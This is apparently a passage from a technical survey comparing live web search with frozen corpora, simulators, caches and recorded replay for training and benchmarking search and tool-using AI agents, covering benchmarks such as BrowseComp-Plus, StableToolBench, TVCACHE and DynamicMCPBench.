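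Another experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* suggests that the simulator's instructions matter more than the use of simulation. The team trained agents on simulated MCP tools and tested them on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of tasks across 32 software applications. With a plain simulator, the score fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. With a simulator told to inject errors and hold back intermediate results, the score rose to 36.1%. For search, the team used the withholding instructions from the start, so there is no plain-simulator run for comparison.

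An agent can also learn bad habits from a simulator. *VideoResearchAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that researches questions using online videos, warns that simulated results are cleaner than real ones, so an agent may learn to trust the top result without checking it and never practise recovering from a failed search. To prevent this, the training program retrieves a pool of candidates for each query and randomly alters the results before the agent sees them. The idea comes from robotics, where engineers vary the conditions in a simulation to cover those in the real world.

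### Offline environments for quick experiments

Some developers use an offline environment alongside live training. The developers of Tongyi DeepResearch built one from a 2024 copy of Wikipedia, with local versions of the search tools and questions written for that collection. They used it to test training methods quickly and cheaply before running them on the live web.

*REDSearcher* (2026), which presents an agent for very long searches, describes a larger offline environment of this kind. It holds tens of millions of documents from Wikipedia and stored search results, and the agent uses it through the same interface as the live tools. The developers added noise to make the environment more realistic and used it for early experiments. The agent averaged about 100 tool calls per rollout before reinforcement learning and 90 after it. With live tools, 100 calls per rollout would mean about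 100,000 calls to live services in a training step of 1,024 rollouts, the size that Zhou and colleagues used.

When developers use an offline environment to compare two methods, the results only need to match the live web on which method is better, even if the agents trained offline would not work well there. The comparison can still be wrong if, for example, the offline pages always load. A method that teaches agents to try another source when a page fails would then show no benefit, and the developers might drop it. Added noise reduces this risk only if it resembles the failures that occur on the live web.

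### Disagreements that remain

The comparisons differ greatly in how much they held fixed:

| Comparison | Held fixed | Scale | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher and R1-Searcher | Model size, test questions | 125 questions for the largest gap | Very little about training, since chance or the test tools could explain the gap |
| The 7-billion-parameter agents in *Rethinking the Design* | Model size, test questions, grader | 1,176 questions, four attempts each | A ranking of finished agents |
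| ProMMSearchAgent, live and local | Everything except text search | One run each, five benchmarks | An effect of live training between about −4 and +7 points |
| ASearcher, web and local releases | Developer, starting model, test | 203 questions, best of four attempts | No consistent advantage for either |
| SearchGym and ASearcher's web release | Starting model, test | 203 questions, best of four attempts | Skills learned mostly on invented pages work on the live web |
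| LiteResearcher and AgentCPM-Explore | Model size, benchmarks | Eight benchmarks | Skills learned on saved pages work on the live web |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, simulated and live | Starting model, test | 60 training steps, 200 test tasks | A simulator can teach a useful habit |

Agents do not always need the live web in training. The agents in *ProMMSearchAgent*, *SearchGym*, *LiteResearcher* and *Qwen-AgentWorld* were trained by reinforcement learning without live text search and then performed well with it. Zheng and colleagues' claim that agents need the live web may still hold when the alternative is a narrow collection. R1-Searcher and Search-R1, which did badly in the larger comparison, trained only on Wikipedia, while LiteResearcher's collection covers over a million sites. But ProMMSearchAgent also trained on Wikipedia, with little or no loss in performance, and no experiment has varied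 only the size of the collection.

It is also unclear whether live training gives a better agent for the same number of steps. In the two closest comparisons, ProMMSearchAgent found a small advantage and ASearcher found no consistent one. For the same amount of money or time, local training may well produce a better agent because it allows more steps. Live training could still be better at teaching agents to handle blocked pages and failed searches, but an average score does not measure this separately.

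The evidence on simulated search is the most divided. ZeroSearch ranked last among the 7-billion-parameter agents, but training with Qwen-AgentWorld's simulator gave better results than training with live search. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the simulators had different instructions and the agents had different base models and training questions. A fair test would train the same model on the same real questions with live search, a local index and a simulator, then test every agent on the live web over the same days. Detecting a 2-point difference could again require 16 training runs for each of the three setups, or 48 in all.

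## Frozen document collections and how well they stand in for the live web

Training on a frozen corpus can save money without clearly making an agent worse. For testing, the question is whether an agent's score on saved pages predicts how well it would do on the live web. Scores that are a few points off can still be useful if they rank agents correctly. Several benchmarks now use frozen corpora, and a few have compared the results with live search.

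### Building BrowseComp-Plus

OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. One asks for the title of a publication about cultural traditions, science and cooking, and gives only a latest possible date and a few facts about its three authors. Agents normally answer these questions with live search. Chen, Ma and colleagues, in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built a fixed corpus for them in five steps:

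1. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question together with its answer and told it to find web pages that support every clue. This is much easier than finding the answer, but o3 still produced no usable evidence for 124 questions.
2. They downloaded the pages, and dropped another 137 questions because at least one page would not load or did not exist.
3. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supports each clue and judged whether the documents were enough to answer the whole question. If not, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. They kept 830 questions.
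4. To add misleading documents, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, such as which publications mention culinary innovations. The researchers sent these to Google and saved up to 100 results for each. Such pages match part of a question but usually do not help to answer it.
5. They removed duplicates, which left 100,195 documents, and indexed them for searching.

On average, a question has about six supporting documents, three of which contain the answer, and 76 misleading ones. The agent's search tool returns the first 512 tokens of each of the five best matches. For 86.5% of the questions, the first 512 tokens of at least one document include the answer. Searching a frozen corpus can return results for new queries, which replaying recorded calls cannot do.

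The selection removed a third of BrowseComp, including some of the tasks that depend most on live services. For example, the researchers dropped 42 questions that require distances from Google Maps, because no saved page could replace the map service. They also dropped 13 questions with ambiguous answers.

### What a fixed corpus can separate

Chen and colleagues tested each agent without search and with different search programs. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B compares vectors that represent meaning. These are some of the results:

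| Agent | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Search-R1, 32B version | 0.5% | 3.9% | 10.4% |

Each row shows the effect of the search program alone, because the agent and the documents stay the same. With the better program, GPT-5 scored 14 points higher and made slightly fewer searches. Comparing live services such as Brave and Tavily cannot isolate the effect of ranking, because they also cover different pages.

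Each column compares agents that use the same search tool, but the agents' ranking depends on the tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 by 3.5 points with BM25 and lost to it by 7.5 points with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A frozen corpus therefore makes a comparison fair for one search tool, but the result may not hold for another.

The researchers could also skip the search and give an agent all the supporting documents. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly with the documents, so most of its failures when searching came from not finding the evidence. In the first version of the paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on Qwen3-32B, which scored 83.3% with the documents and 10.4% when it had to search for them. The gap between the two models grew from 10 points with the documents to 25 with search. Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, which explains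 much of the difference.

*ScholarGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the stages of a literature search. The benchmark has 2,536 queries and a fixed collection of 570,000 papers in computer science, physics and mathematics. For each query, it records which of the correct papers the agent retrieved and which it kept. On a sample of 200 queries, Gemini 3 Pro retrieved 95.8% of the correct papers and kept nearly all of them. Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode retrieved 58.0% but kept only 45.8%, so it rejected about a fifth of the correct papers it had found.

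Academic papers are well suited to a frozen collection, since titles and abstracts rarely change and a date limit can exclude later work. But the main experiments in *ScholarGym* do not include live search, so they cannot show whether agents would rank in the same order using live search.

### Crawls, saved pages and a dated Wikipedia

*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) uses two general web crawls instead of choosing pages for each question. One is the English part of ClueWeb22-B, with about 87 million frequently visited pages from 2022. The other is part of FineWeb, with over 180 million English pages from late 2024. Agents can search either crawl through a free online service, which usually responds in under half a second. They can also fetch a page's saved text by its address, so a grader checking a citation reads the same text the agent did.

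*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) has a separate collection of saved web pages for each of its 89 research tasks. To build each collection, a program searched for background on the task, used the results to write more specific searches, and saved the pages that these returned. The median number of pages per task ranged from about 10,000 for tasks that check a claim to 111,000 for tasks that gather evidence.

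Agents reach the saved pages through a tool called RetroSearch, which sends each query to Google using Serper and removes any result it has no saved copy of. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a new snippet for each remaining page, and the agent receives the list in Google's usual format.

RetroSearch freezes the pages but not the ranking, so some of the changes that Shao and colleagues measured in Google's results would affect its results too. It would also stop working if Serper closed, as the Bing Search APIs did. *BrowseComp-Plus* and *DeepResearchGym* avoid both problems because they rank the documents themselves.

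*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 July 2026. The benchmark has 144 research tasks and 44,102 grading criteria, all based on links between Wikipedia articles. In the local setup, every model uses the same harness and budget, and can search and open pages only in that copy.

### RetroSearch compared with live search

Bosse and colleagues ran 11 agents with both live search and RetroSearch. These are their average scores out of 100:

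| Agent | Live web | RetroSearch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 49 | 44 | −5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 48 | 39 | −9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 46 | +1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 40 | −2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 41 | 34 | −7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 30 | −1 |
| Mistral Small | 30 | 27 | −3 |
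| GPT-4 Turbo | 27 | 23 | −4 |
| Gemma 3 | 20 | 24 | +4 |

Agents rank similarly on the live web and with RetroSearch, with a rank correlation of 0.92. RetroSearch reliably separated strong agents from weak ones but was less dependable for agents with similar scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking was 3 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the live web and 7 points behind it with RetroSearch.

Much of that reshuffling could be due to chance, because each agent attempted each task only twice. If these agents varied between attempts as much as the GAIA agents that Mustahsan and colleagues tested, the differences in the last column would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points from chance alone, compared with the 3.6 observed. Freezing may therefore have lowered every agent's score by about the same amount, though the data do not rule out a larger effect on some agents.

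The average fall of 3.2 points is about three times its standard error, so it is harder to explain by chance. Missing pages are a likely cause. The snippets may also have contributed, because RetroSearch writes them from only the first 5,096 characters of a page and so misses any fact further down. These problems outweighed any benefit from saved pages, which always load and never block the agent.

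Bosse and colleagues also plotted the differences for each of the eight task types. Many individual differences were not zero, but they give no averages by type, so it is unclear whether, for example, freezing affects tasks that look up one number less than tasks that compile a dataset. They collected all the results within two months, so the comparison covers recently saved pages, not ones that are years old.

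In *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-5 scored 59.9% with live Google search. On the frozen collection, it scored 55.9% with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so the frozen test can be harder or easier than the live one, depending on the search program. Chen and colleagues give a live score only for GPT-5, so their results don't show whether the two tests rank agents in the same order.

### When the reference pages are in the corpus

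Ning and colleagues ran five systems on 1,000 questions, once with each system's usual commercial search and once with the 2022 crawl. Their main measure is the percentage of key points from a set of reference pages that appear in the system's report:

| System | Commercial search | Frozen crawl |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9 | 42.8 |
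| Search-o1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| Search-R1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

They conclude that the frozen crawl is a reliable substitute for commercial search. Systems rank in nearly the same order with either one, except that two systems that tied when using commercial search are almost 8 points apart when using the crawl.

However, this comparison favours the frozen crawl. The grader took the key points from reference pages that Bing users clicked when they asked these questions, and the click records cover pages in ClueWeb22, the source of the frozen crawl. The frozen search can therefore return those same pages. A commercial service might return a newer page that is just as good but makes different points, and the report would get no credit for them. Repeating the test with the 2024 crawl could reduce this advantage.

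Results for individual questions agreed less well than the averages. For the stronger systems, coverage of key points correlated moderately to highly between the two kinds of search. The correlation was lowest for how well citations supported the claims. Some of this disagreement would also appear between two runs with the same search service, so the correlations do not isolate the effect of changing the search.

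### An 11.67-point gap in DRBench Pro

The largest difference in favour of live search comes from a supplementary test by Huang and colleagues. They took 24 of their tasks and ran DeepSeek V4 Flash in LangChain Open Deep Research, an open-source harness that searched the live web through Tavily. It scored 11.67 points higher overall than the same model in the local setup:

| | Live harness | Local setup |
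|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 57.11 | 45.43 |
| Breadth | 51.98 | 45.49 |
| Depth | 63.29 | 46.48 |
| Successful searches per task | 133.67 | 9.88 |
| Words per report | 7,130 | 1,437 |

Breadth measures how many directions of a topic the report covers, and depth measures how far it follows chains of related facts. The overall score for a task is their geometric mean, $\sqrt{BD}$.

The harness changed along with the search tool, so the gap does not measure the effect of freezing alone. The live harness made almost 14 times as many searches and wrote reports five times as long, which gave it more room to meet the criteria. Huang and colleagues suggest that its larger budget and its way of supervising and combining research may explain the gain.

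In another of their experiments, with seven models in the local setup, 47% of the criteria that the retrieved pages fully met were no longer fully met once the models wrote their final reports. On a set of 24 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash's reports scored about 44, while the material it retrieved would have scored about 52. A harness that wrote longer reports could therefore gain several points from the same Wikipedia pages.

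Qwen3.8 Max shows a gap of similar size in the opposite direction. Over all 144 tasks, it scored 47.94 in the local setup and 36.53 with its provider's live search, although its live-search reports were longer. This comparison has the same problem, since the provider's service also organises the research differently. Another problem is that the criteria come from Wikipedia, the only source in the local setup.

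A clean test would keep the harness, budget and report length fixed and switch only the search and page-opening tools between the saved copy and the live web. Yan and colleagues came closer to this in *ProMMSearchAgent*, where Google's results led to more correct answers than a local index did for the same queries. But that index covered only Wikipedia, so the result may not apply to larger collections.

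### Missing pages and unusual searches

A frozen corpus can penalise an agent for taking a valid but unexpected route to the answer, because that route may require a page that nobody saved. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, o3 proposed the first set of supporting pages, so the corpus may favour agents that search like o3, although students replaced many of its choices. Bosse and colleagues suspect that more capable agents will take more predictable routes, but they acknowledge that a frozen corpus could hide new approaches. In that case, the benchmark would underrate the best agents.

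One remedy for missing pages is to save more of them. Bosse and colleagues saved up to 189,000 pages for a single task and let agents use the pages saved for other tasks. They also fall back on Common Crawl, a public web archive, but most news sites block its crawler. The crawls in *DeepResearchGym* cover far more of the web but may not contain the answer to a given question. *BrowseComp-Plus* guarantees one complete route to each answer but offers fewer alternative routes. Logging how often agents request an unsaved page, and how often they then fail, would show how serious the problem is for each corpus.

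Missing pages can also make a task too easy. Bosse and colleagues point out that designers can predict the path to the right answer more easily than the many paths to wrong ones. If a corpus contains the official figure but none of the outdated or misleading figures that a live search would return, the agent has fewer chances to make a mistake.

### Small collections make searching easier

The 100,195 documents of *BrowseComp-Plus* are a tiny part of the web, so a good search program has few pages to choose from. To test whether this matters, Chen and colleagues added millions of educational web pages and retested two agents:

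| Agent and search program | 100,195 documents | 9.77 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, BM25 | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Search-R1, BM25 | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Search-R1, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.4% | 8.3% |

They argue that the original corpus is large enough because the larger one leads to the same conclusions about which agents and search programs are better. The rankings stayed much the same, but the size of the differences changed. For Qwen3-32B, the advantage of the better search program shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, which could be chance with 830 questions. Researchers using the small corpus to decide whether a better search program is worth its cost might therefore overestimate the benefit.

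The test also used only two weak agents, which make fewer than two searches per question. A stronger agent that searches more than 20 times might recover from a poor first result, so its score might drop less. But nobody chose the added pages to mislead agents on these questions, so the live web could be harder than the larger corpus. GPT-5 scored 10 points lower with Google than with the best search program on the small corpus, which is consistent with the live web being harder, but Google also ranks pages differently.

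### Facts that go out of date

The documents and answer key of a frozen corpus both stay fixed, so changes to the web cannot make a question unanswerable. However, a newer model may be marked wrong for answering with more recent facts it learned in training, unless the question includes a date.

Bosse and colleagues expect to save new pages and rerun the benchmark periodically. *DeepResearchGym* offers crawls from 2022 and 2024, so researchers can run the same agent on both and measure how much the age of the corpus affects its results. They can't use either crawl to test how an agent handles this week's news. Ning and colleagues acknowledge this limit for new or fast-changing topics.

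### Answers that models remember

Without search, GPT-5 answered 26% of the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions and o3 about 20%, while most other models scored below 5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and o3 may have been trained on BrowseComp. The scores could also reflect broader general knowledge, which a no-search test cannot distinguish from memorised answers.

Freezing the documents keeps newly posted answers out of the search results, which prevents much of the search-time contamination that affects live tests. Answers can still enter training data, and this becomes more likely the longer the same public questions are reused.

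Testing every model without tools shows how large the problem could be. If GPT-5 would have answered those 26% correctly without searching, then searching added at most 44 points to its score of 70.1%. Bosse and colleagues also ran their tasks without tools, and they keep most of the tasks private, with eight published as examples. Private tasks give better protection, but outsiders cannot check them for errors, and the provider of a hosted model still receives the questions during a test.

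### What freezing leaves to vary

A fixed corpus with a fixed index keeps pages and rankings from changing, and testing on a local copy also avoids a search company's outages and rate limits, but the agent's own randomness remains. If an agent varied between attempts as much as GPT-5 did on GAIA, its score from a single run through the 830 questions would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points.

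Changing the grader can change the score by more than that. Chen and colleagues graded GPT-5's answers from the runs with Qwen3-Embedding-8B in three ways. The score was 70.1% with GPT-4.1 as the grader, 71.7% with Qwen3-32B, and 65.2% when a program checked whether the response contained the exact text of the reference answer. If a provider withdraws a grader and the benchmark's maintainers replace it, agents' scores could rise or fall even though their answers are the same.

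Updates to hosted models are harder to control. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that their outputs are not fully reproducible because the systems they tested depend on proprietary models that keep changing. RetroSearch itself uses a hosted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write its snippets, so an update could change what agents read about the same saved pages. Testers can avoid these updates by running open models on their own machines. If their serving software also gives repeatable outputs, they could repeat a whole run exactly.

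## Caches, recorded replay and simulated tools

A frozen corpus can replace a search engine, but not the currency converters, customer databases and command lines that agents also use. For these, experimenters can store the results of real calls and return them later, or have a language model write plausible results. Either way, they need a rule for unrecorded calls and a way to handle tools whose results depend on the agent's earlier actions.

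### StableToolBench: a cache with a simulator behind it

ToolBench, a benchmark from 2023, tests agents on thousands of public APIs (online services that programs can call) from the RapidAPI marketplace. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reran four agents with the original settings, and all four scored lower than before. ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools, fell from 57% to 34% with one prompting strategy and from 25% to 15% with another. GPT-3.5 fell from 54.5% to 53.2% and from 41.5% to 35.2%.

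GPT-4 Turbo wrote calls to test how many of the APIs still worked. Of about 16,500 calls, 44.4% succeeded, 49.2% were classed as "unavailable", and 6.4% lacked authorisation. However, more than half of the "unavailable" results were parsing errors caused by faults in the benchmark's own copy of the documentation. Excluding those errors, about 60% of the calls succeeded. There was no earlier scan to compare with, so the figures do not show how many APIs had stopped working since the benchmark's release.

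Unreliable grading may also explain part of the fall in scores. ToolBench used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each task was solvable, and an unsolvable task counted as a pass. GPT-3.5 labelled 23 to 40 of 200 tasks unsolvable when grading one strategy and 54 to 68 of the same tasks when grading the other. Three runs of the same agent scored 33.0%, 31.5% and 37.5%. The smallest of the four declines could therefore be noise, but ToolLLaMA's 23-point fall is much too large to be.

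StableToolBench keeps the tasks that at least two of three stronger models judged solvable, and sends every tool call through a server that works as follows:

1. The server looks in a cache for a stored result. The key consists of the API's category, the tool, the API's name and the arguments, and all four must match.
2. If there is no match, the server calls the real API.
3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response, using the API's documentation and up to five stored examples of real calls.
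4. The server adds the new result to the cache, whether it is real or simulated.

The cache grew to about 165,000 results. In a rerun of agents whose earlier calls had helped to fill it, 97% of calls matched a stored result. The rate was 76% to 91% for newer models and about 12% when the cache held only ToolBench's original records. If calls match independently, all five calls in a five-call rollout will match 86% of the time at a 97% hit rate, but 25% of the time at a 76% hit rate.

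Saving simulated results makes later runs more repeatable, but it also makes any invented fact permanent. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel planning for groups, avoids this problem. When a call has no stored result, a language model writes one based on the eight most similar stored calls, and the program logs it in a separate file. The maintainers can later repeat the logged calls on the real services and add the true results to the cache.

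### Stable scores and invented facts

Guo and colleagues tested the server's stability by making some of the working tools unavailable, so that the server had to simulate them. Even with half of these tools switched off, no agent's score changed by more than 2 points. Without the server, scores had fallen considerably.

This shows that the simulator can keep a benchmark running, but not that its results are true. Its instructions are to leave the error field empty and give every response "practical content", so the simulated version of a broken tool nearly always works. Guo and colleagues argue that a simulator does not need to return today's actual temperature, only a reasonable one. A reasonable temperature is enough to test whether an agent can choose a weather tool and use its result, but not whether the agent's final answer is correct.

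They also asked three people to compare real and simulated responses from 70 APIs. The annotators often could not decide which looked more real, and when they could, they chose the simulated one more often. A reviewer judged that 90% of a sample of 50 simulated responses reasonably followed the documentation. But real services often return messier responses, and people who cannot check the facts will probably prefer one that is complete and well formatted.

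The simulator and the grader can both change too. One agent's score ranged from 73.2% to 77.3% when the simulator used different versions of GPT-4 Turbo and different temperatures. Changing the grader probably had a larger effect. In February 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 73.2% and GPT-3.5 scored 68.1% with the same prompting strategy. In May, a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo graded the agents, and GPT-3.5 came out ahead, with 63.0% to GPT-4 Turbo's 60.6%. The agents may also have produced new answers in between, so the new grader may not explain the whole change.

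### Training a model to imitate APIs

Many of the same researchers later replaced the hosted simulator with a model that anyone can run. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes MirrorAPI, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 95,000 requests and responses from more than 7,000 APIs.

They measured its fidelity in three ways. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 10 how well each response followed the documentation and the request. BLEU measured how many short word sequences the simulated response shared with the real one, on a scale of 0 to 100. A third measure compared vectors that represent the meaning of the two responses, and mostly agreed with BLEU. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no special training for the task, is included for comparison:

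| Test calls | BLEU, MirrorAPI | BLEU, o1-preview | GPT-4o's rating, MirrorAPI | GPT-4o's rating, o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIs seen in training, successful calls | 74–86 | 12–16 | 8.6–8.8 | 4.1–6.1 |
| New APIs, successful calls | 36 | 19 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| New APIs, failed calls | 90 | 8 | 8.3 | 1.8 |

MirrorAPI imitates familiar APIs well and new ones much less well, except for error messages, which tend to have standard wording. On successful calls to new APIs, GPT-4o rated o1-preview's responses higher than MirrorAPI's even though they were less like the real ones, so GPT-4o's ratings measure plausibility more than accuracy. BLEU is also a weak test of accuracy, because a response with the right layout but the wrong price would still score highly.

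The researchers also ran three models on 158 tasks with real tools, with tools simulated by GPT-4o, and with MirrorAPI. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with real tools, while scores with GPT-4o's simulation were much lower. These scores are better evidence than text similarity because they measure the effect on the agent. But they cover only tasks in which the real APIs worked, since the researchers had first removed the rest.

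Simulated tools can also change which methods appear to work. Depth-first search lets an agent go back and try another call after a dead end. In the 2024 tests, ToolLLaMA scored 46.6% with depth-first search and 33.9% without it. When a version of MirrorAPI adapted to the benchmark simulated the tools, the scores were 22.9% and 22.8%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrank because fewer APIs failed, so agents had less need to retry. The grader and other settings had also changed, but the explanation is plausible because MirrorAPI does not imitate connection failures.

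### Why the same call can need a different answer

A cache that matches calls only by tool and arguments gives wrong results when the agent can change what the tool reads. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that prints the file foo.py, edits it, and prints it again. The two print commands are identical, so a simple cache returns the old text the second time. The agent may conclude that its edit failed and repeat it, and a training program would then penalise the agent for an error the cache caused.

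The same problem occurs between tasks. Two agents working on different videos may make identical calls to caption the first two segments. Adding the video's name to the cache key would fix this case, but a key for a command line would have to cover every file, installed package and setting that the agent might have changed.

TVCACHE, the caching system that the paper presents, therefore uses the whole history of calls as the key. For each task, it builds a tree in which each node holds a call, its result and sometimes a snapshot of the sandbox after that call. Suppose an earlier rollout cloned a code repository, installed its packages and ran the tests. When a new rollout makes a call, the system does the following:

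1. It finds the longest path in the tree that matches the new rollout's calls from the beginning. This is called longest-prefix matching.
2. If the whole sequence matches, such as clone, install and test, it returns the stored result without running anything.
3. If only the first part matches, such as clone and install followed by a command to print a file, it looks for a snapshot at the last matching node. It makes a separate copy of that snapshot, called a fork, and runs the remaining calls there.
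4. If that node has no snapshot, it runs the whole sequence in a new sandbox.
5. It adds the new call and result to the tree, so that later rollouts can use them.

In the file example, the second print command comes after an edit, so its history differs from the first one's and the system does not reuse the old text. To save space, the system takes a snapshot only when rerunning a call would take longer than saving and restoring the sandbox. Developers can also mark tools that never change anything, and the system ignores calls to them when it compares histories. Two rollouts that load the same video and ask the same questions in a different order can therefore share results.

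### Hit rates, speed and rewards with TVCACHE

The share of calls that found a stored result depended heavily on the task:

| Training tasks | Average hit rate | Average share of rollout time spent on tools |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 14–25% | 43% |
| Database queries | 33% | 7% |
| Questions about videos | 64% | 12% |

Cache hit rates rose during training as the trees grew, and reached 70% or more on the video tasks. Every video rollout must begin with the same two steps, and many then request captions for the same segments. Calls that contain a written question matched less often, because a small change in wording creates a new cache key.

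The largest gain in speed was on the harder command-line tasks, where the median time per call fell from 18.68 to 2.70 seconds, a 6.9-fold reduction. Only about 14% of those calls reused a stored result, far too few to reduce the median that much. According to the paper's appendix, most of the gain came from preparing sandboxes before rollouts needed them. Trainers could get much of this benefit without storing any results.

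Vijaya Kumar and colleagues overestimate how much caching speeds up database queries. Returning a stored result took 6.5 milliseconds instead of 56.6, which is 8.7 times faster, and they multiply this by the 33% hit rate to get an expected speedup of 2.9. But the other 67% of calls still take the full time, so the average falls to about 40 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.4.

To check that caching did not harm learning, the TVCACHE paper compares training rewards with and without the cache. The curves closely matched for all three kinds of task. Caching should be harmless in this way if a tool's result depends only on the sandbox and the arguments. In the earlier notation $r = f(a, s, d, \varepsilon)$, TVCACHE tracks the state $s$ but ignores the date $d$ and chance $\varepsilon$. This is reasonable for reading a local file but not for searching the web or installing the newest version of a package,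 where the same history can lead to a different result a week later.

The snapshots can also miss part of the state. For command-line tasks, the system uses a Docker function that saves files but not running programs, so a server the agent started in the background would be missing from the copy. In *BunshinRL*, Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026) instead fork the whole workspace, including running programs, memory and screen contents. Combined with a method that predicts likely calls and starts them early, this made rollouts 23% faster with similar rewards. They warn that rerunning earlier calls to rebuild a workspace may give different results, although their own system does this when it has no suitable snapshot. No snapshot can reverse effects outside the sandbox, such as an email the agent has already sent.

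### Recorded replay in DynamicMCPBench

TVCACHE runs the real tool whenever it has no stored result. This suits training, but some tool results in a test can still change over time. Strict replay never calls the live tool. Kamiński and colleagues found that only a third of completed calls to live servers still gave identical results, and they use strict replay to score 24 models on 750 tasks. Every model gets the same recorded results, no matter when it is tested.

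The grader checks for necessary effects, such as calling a suitable tool or obtaining a particular value, and usually ignores their order, so the agent does not have to copy the recorded solution. For 15.5% of the required tool calls, the grader accepts more than one tool. The agent's arguments can also differ slightly from the recorded ones.

In recorded replay, a call with no recorded counterpart returns an error. Suppose the recorded agent found a company's address through a business register, and another agent looks for it on a map service. Both methods might work on the live servers, but in replay the map call fails. Kamiński and colleagues accept this in exchange for comparable scores, and describe their results as lower bounds on what the models can do.

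A human check suggests that the scores could be well below the true level. People reviewed all 750 results from the strongest locally run model and agreed with the grader on 74%. They agreed with about 95% of the recorded passes, so most of the disagreements were about failures. If about half of the results were recorded as passes, the reviewers would have judged nearly half of the recorded failures to be passes. Some of these failures probably came from missing recordings and others from overly strict checks, but the study does not give the proportions. The check also covered only one model, so it cannot show whether replay lowers some models' scores more than others'.

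An agent that works like the one that made the recording should need fewer unrecorded calls. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own model family, but GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on its own family's tasks and 46.4% on the rest. Removing each model's own-family tasks moved GLM-5.1 from second place to third and otherwise hardly changed the ranking.

### How soon an agent leaves the recorded path

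Two experiments with live agents suggest that unrecorded calls will be common. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) took recorded runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the sandbox as it was 30% of the way through, and let a different model continue. In about three-quarters of cases, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one. Only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps still applied.

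Even the original model often departed from its own recorded steps when rerun. At temperature zero, 74% of the recorded steps after the same early point still applied for one model and 27% for the other. Rebuilding the sandbox did not cause this, because 99.99% of about 11,700 repeated commands gave the same success or error code as before.

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, also found that answers were more consistent than the tool calls leading to them. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 simulated data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Replay that requires an identical sequence would therefore often fail, even when the agent reaches the same conclusion. DynamicMCPBench tolerates more variation because it looks up each call separately.

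Khatchadourian argues that a fixed list of responses is not enough, and that every replay needs a stated rule for unmatched calls. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of agents' efficiency, returns a "replay miss" message for these calls, so testers can count them. *Firefly* (2026), which builds training data from real APIs, uses a language model to look for a stored call with the same meaning. If the agent searches for "hotels" and the record contains "hotel", the agent gets the stored result unchanged. If no stored call fits, it gets an error instead of an invented answer. Of the responses that reached agents, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones.

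### Randomness and hidden state in AppWorld

Running everything locally does not guarantee an exact replay either. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as email, music and payments, with local databases. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, took all 71 failed runs from an archive of an agent based on GPT-4o and executed its recorded code again, without calling the model. They used two setups, with two replays of each run in each setup, for a total of 284. One setup used the declared settings, including the starting value of the random number generator. The other also reset the generator before every step. The number of runs that matched the original in both replays depended on what they compared:

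| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes, and final verdict with test counts | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes, and final verdict with test counts | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Final verdict with test counts | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One run was too slow to finish, so its final state is unknown. Most of the 26-run difference in the first row came from login tokens, the temporary codes that prove an agent has signed in. Their expiry times depend on the random number generator and appeared in the printed output. Runs with at most one login request always matched, but with the declared settings, only one of the 30 runs with more than one login request matched.

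These text differences rarely affected the final databases. But Liu and Lu replayed fixed code, whereas a live agent reads the printed output before choosing its next step, so different text could change that choice.

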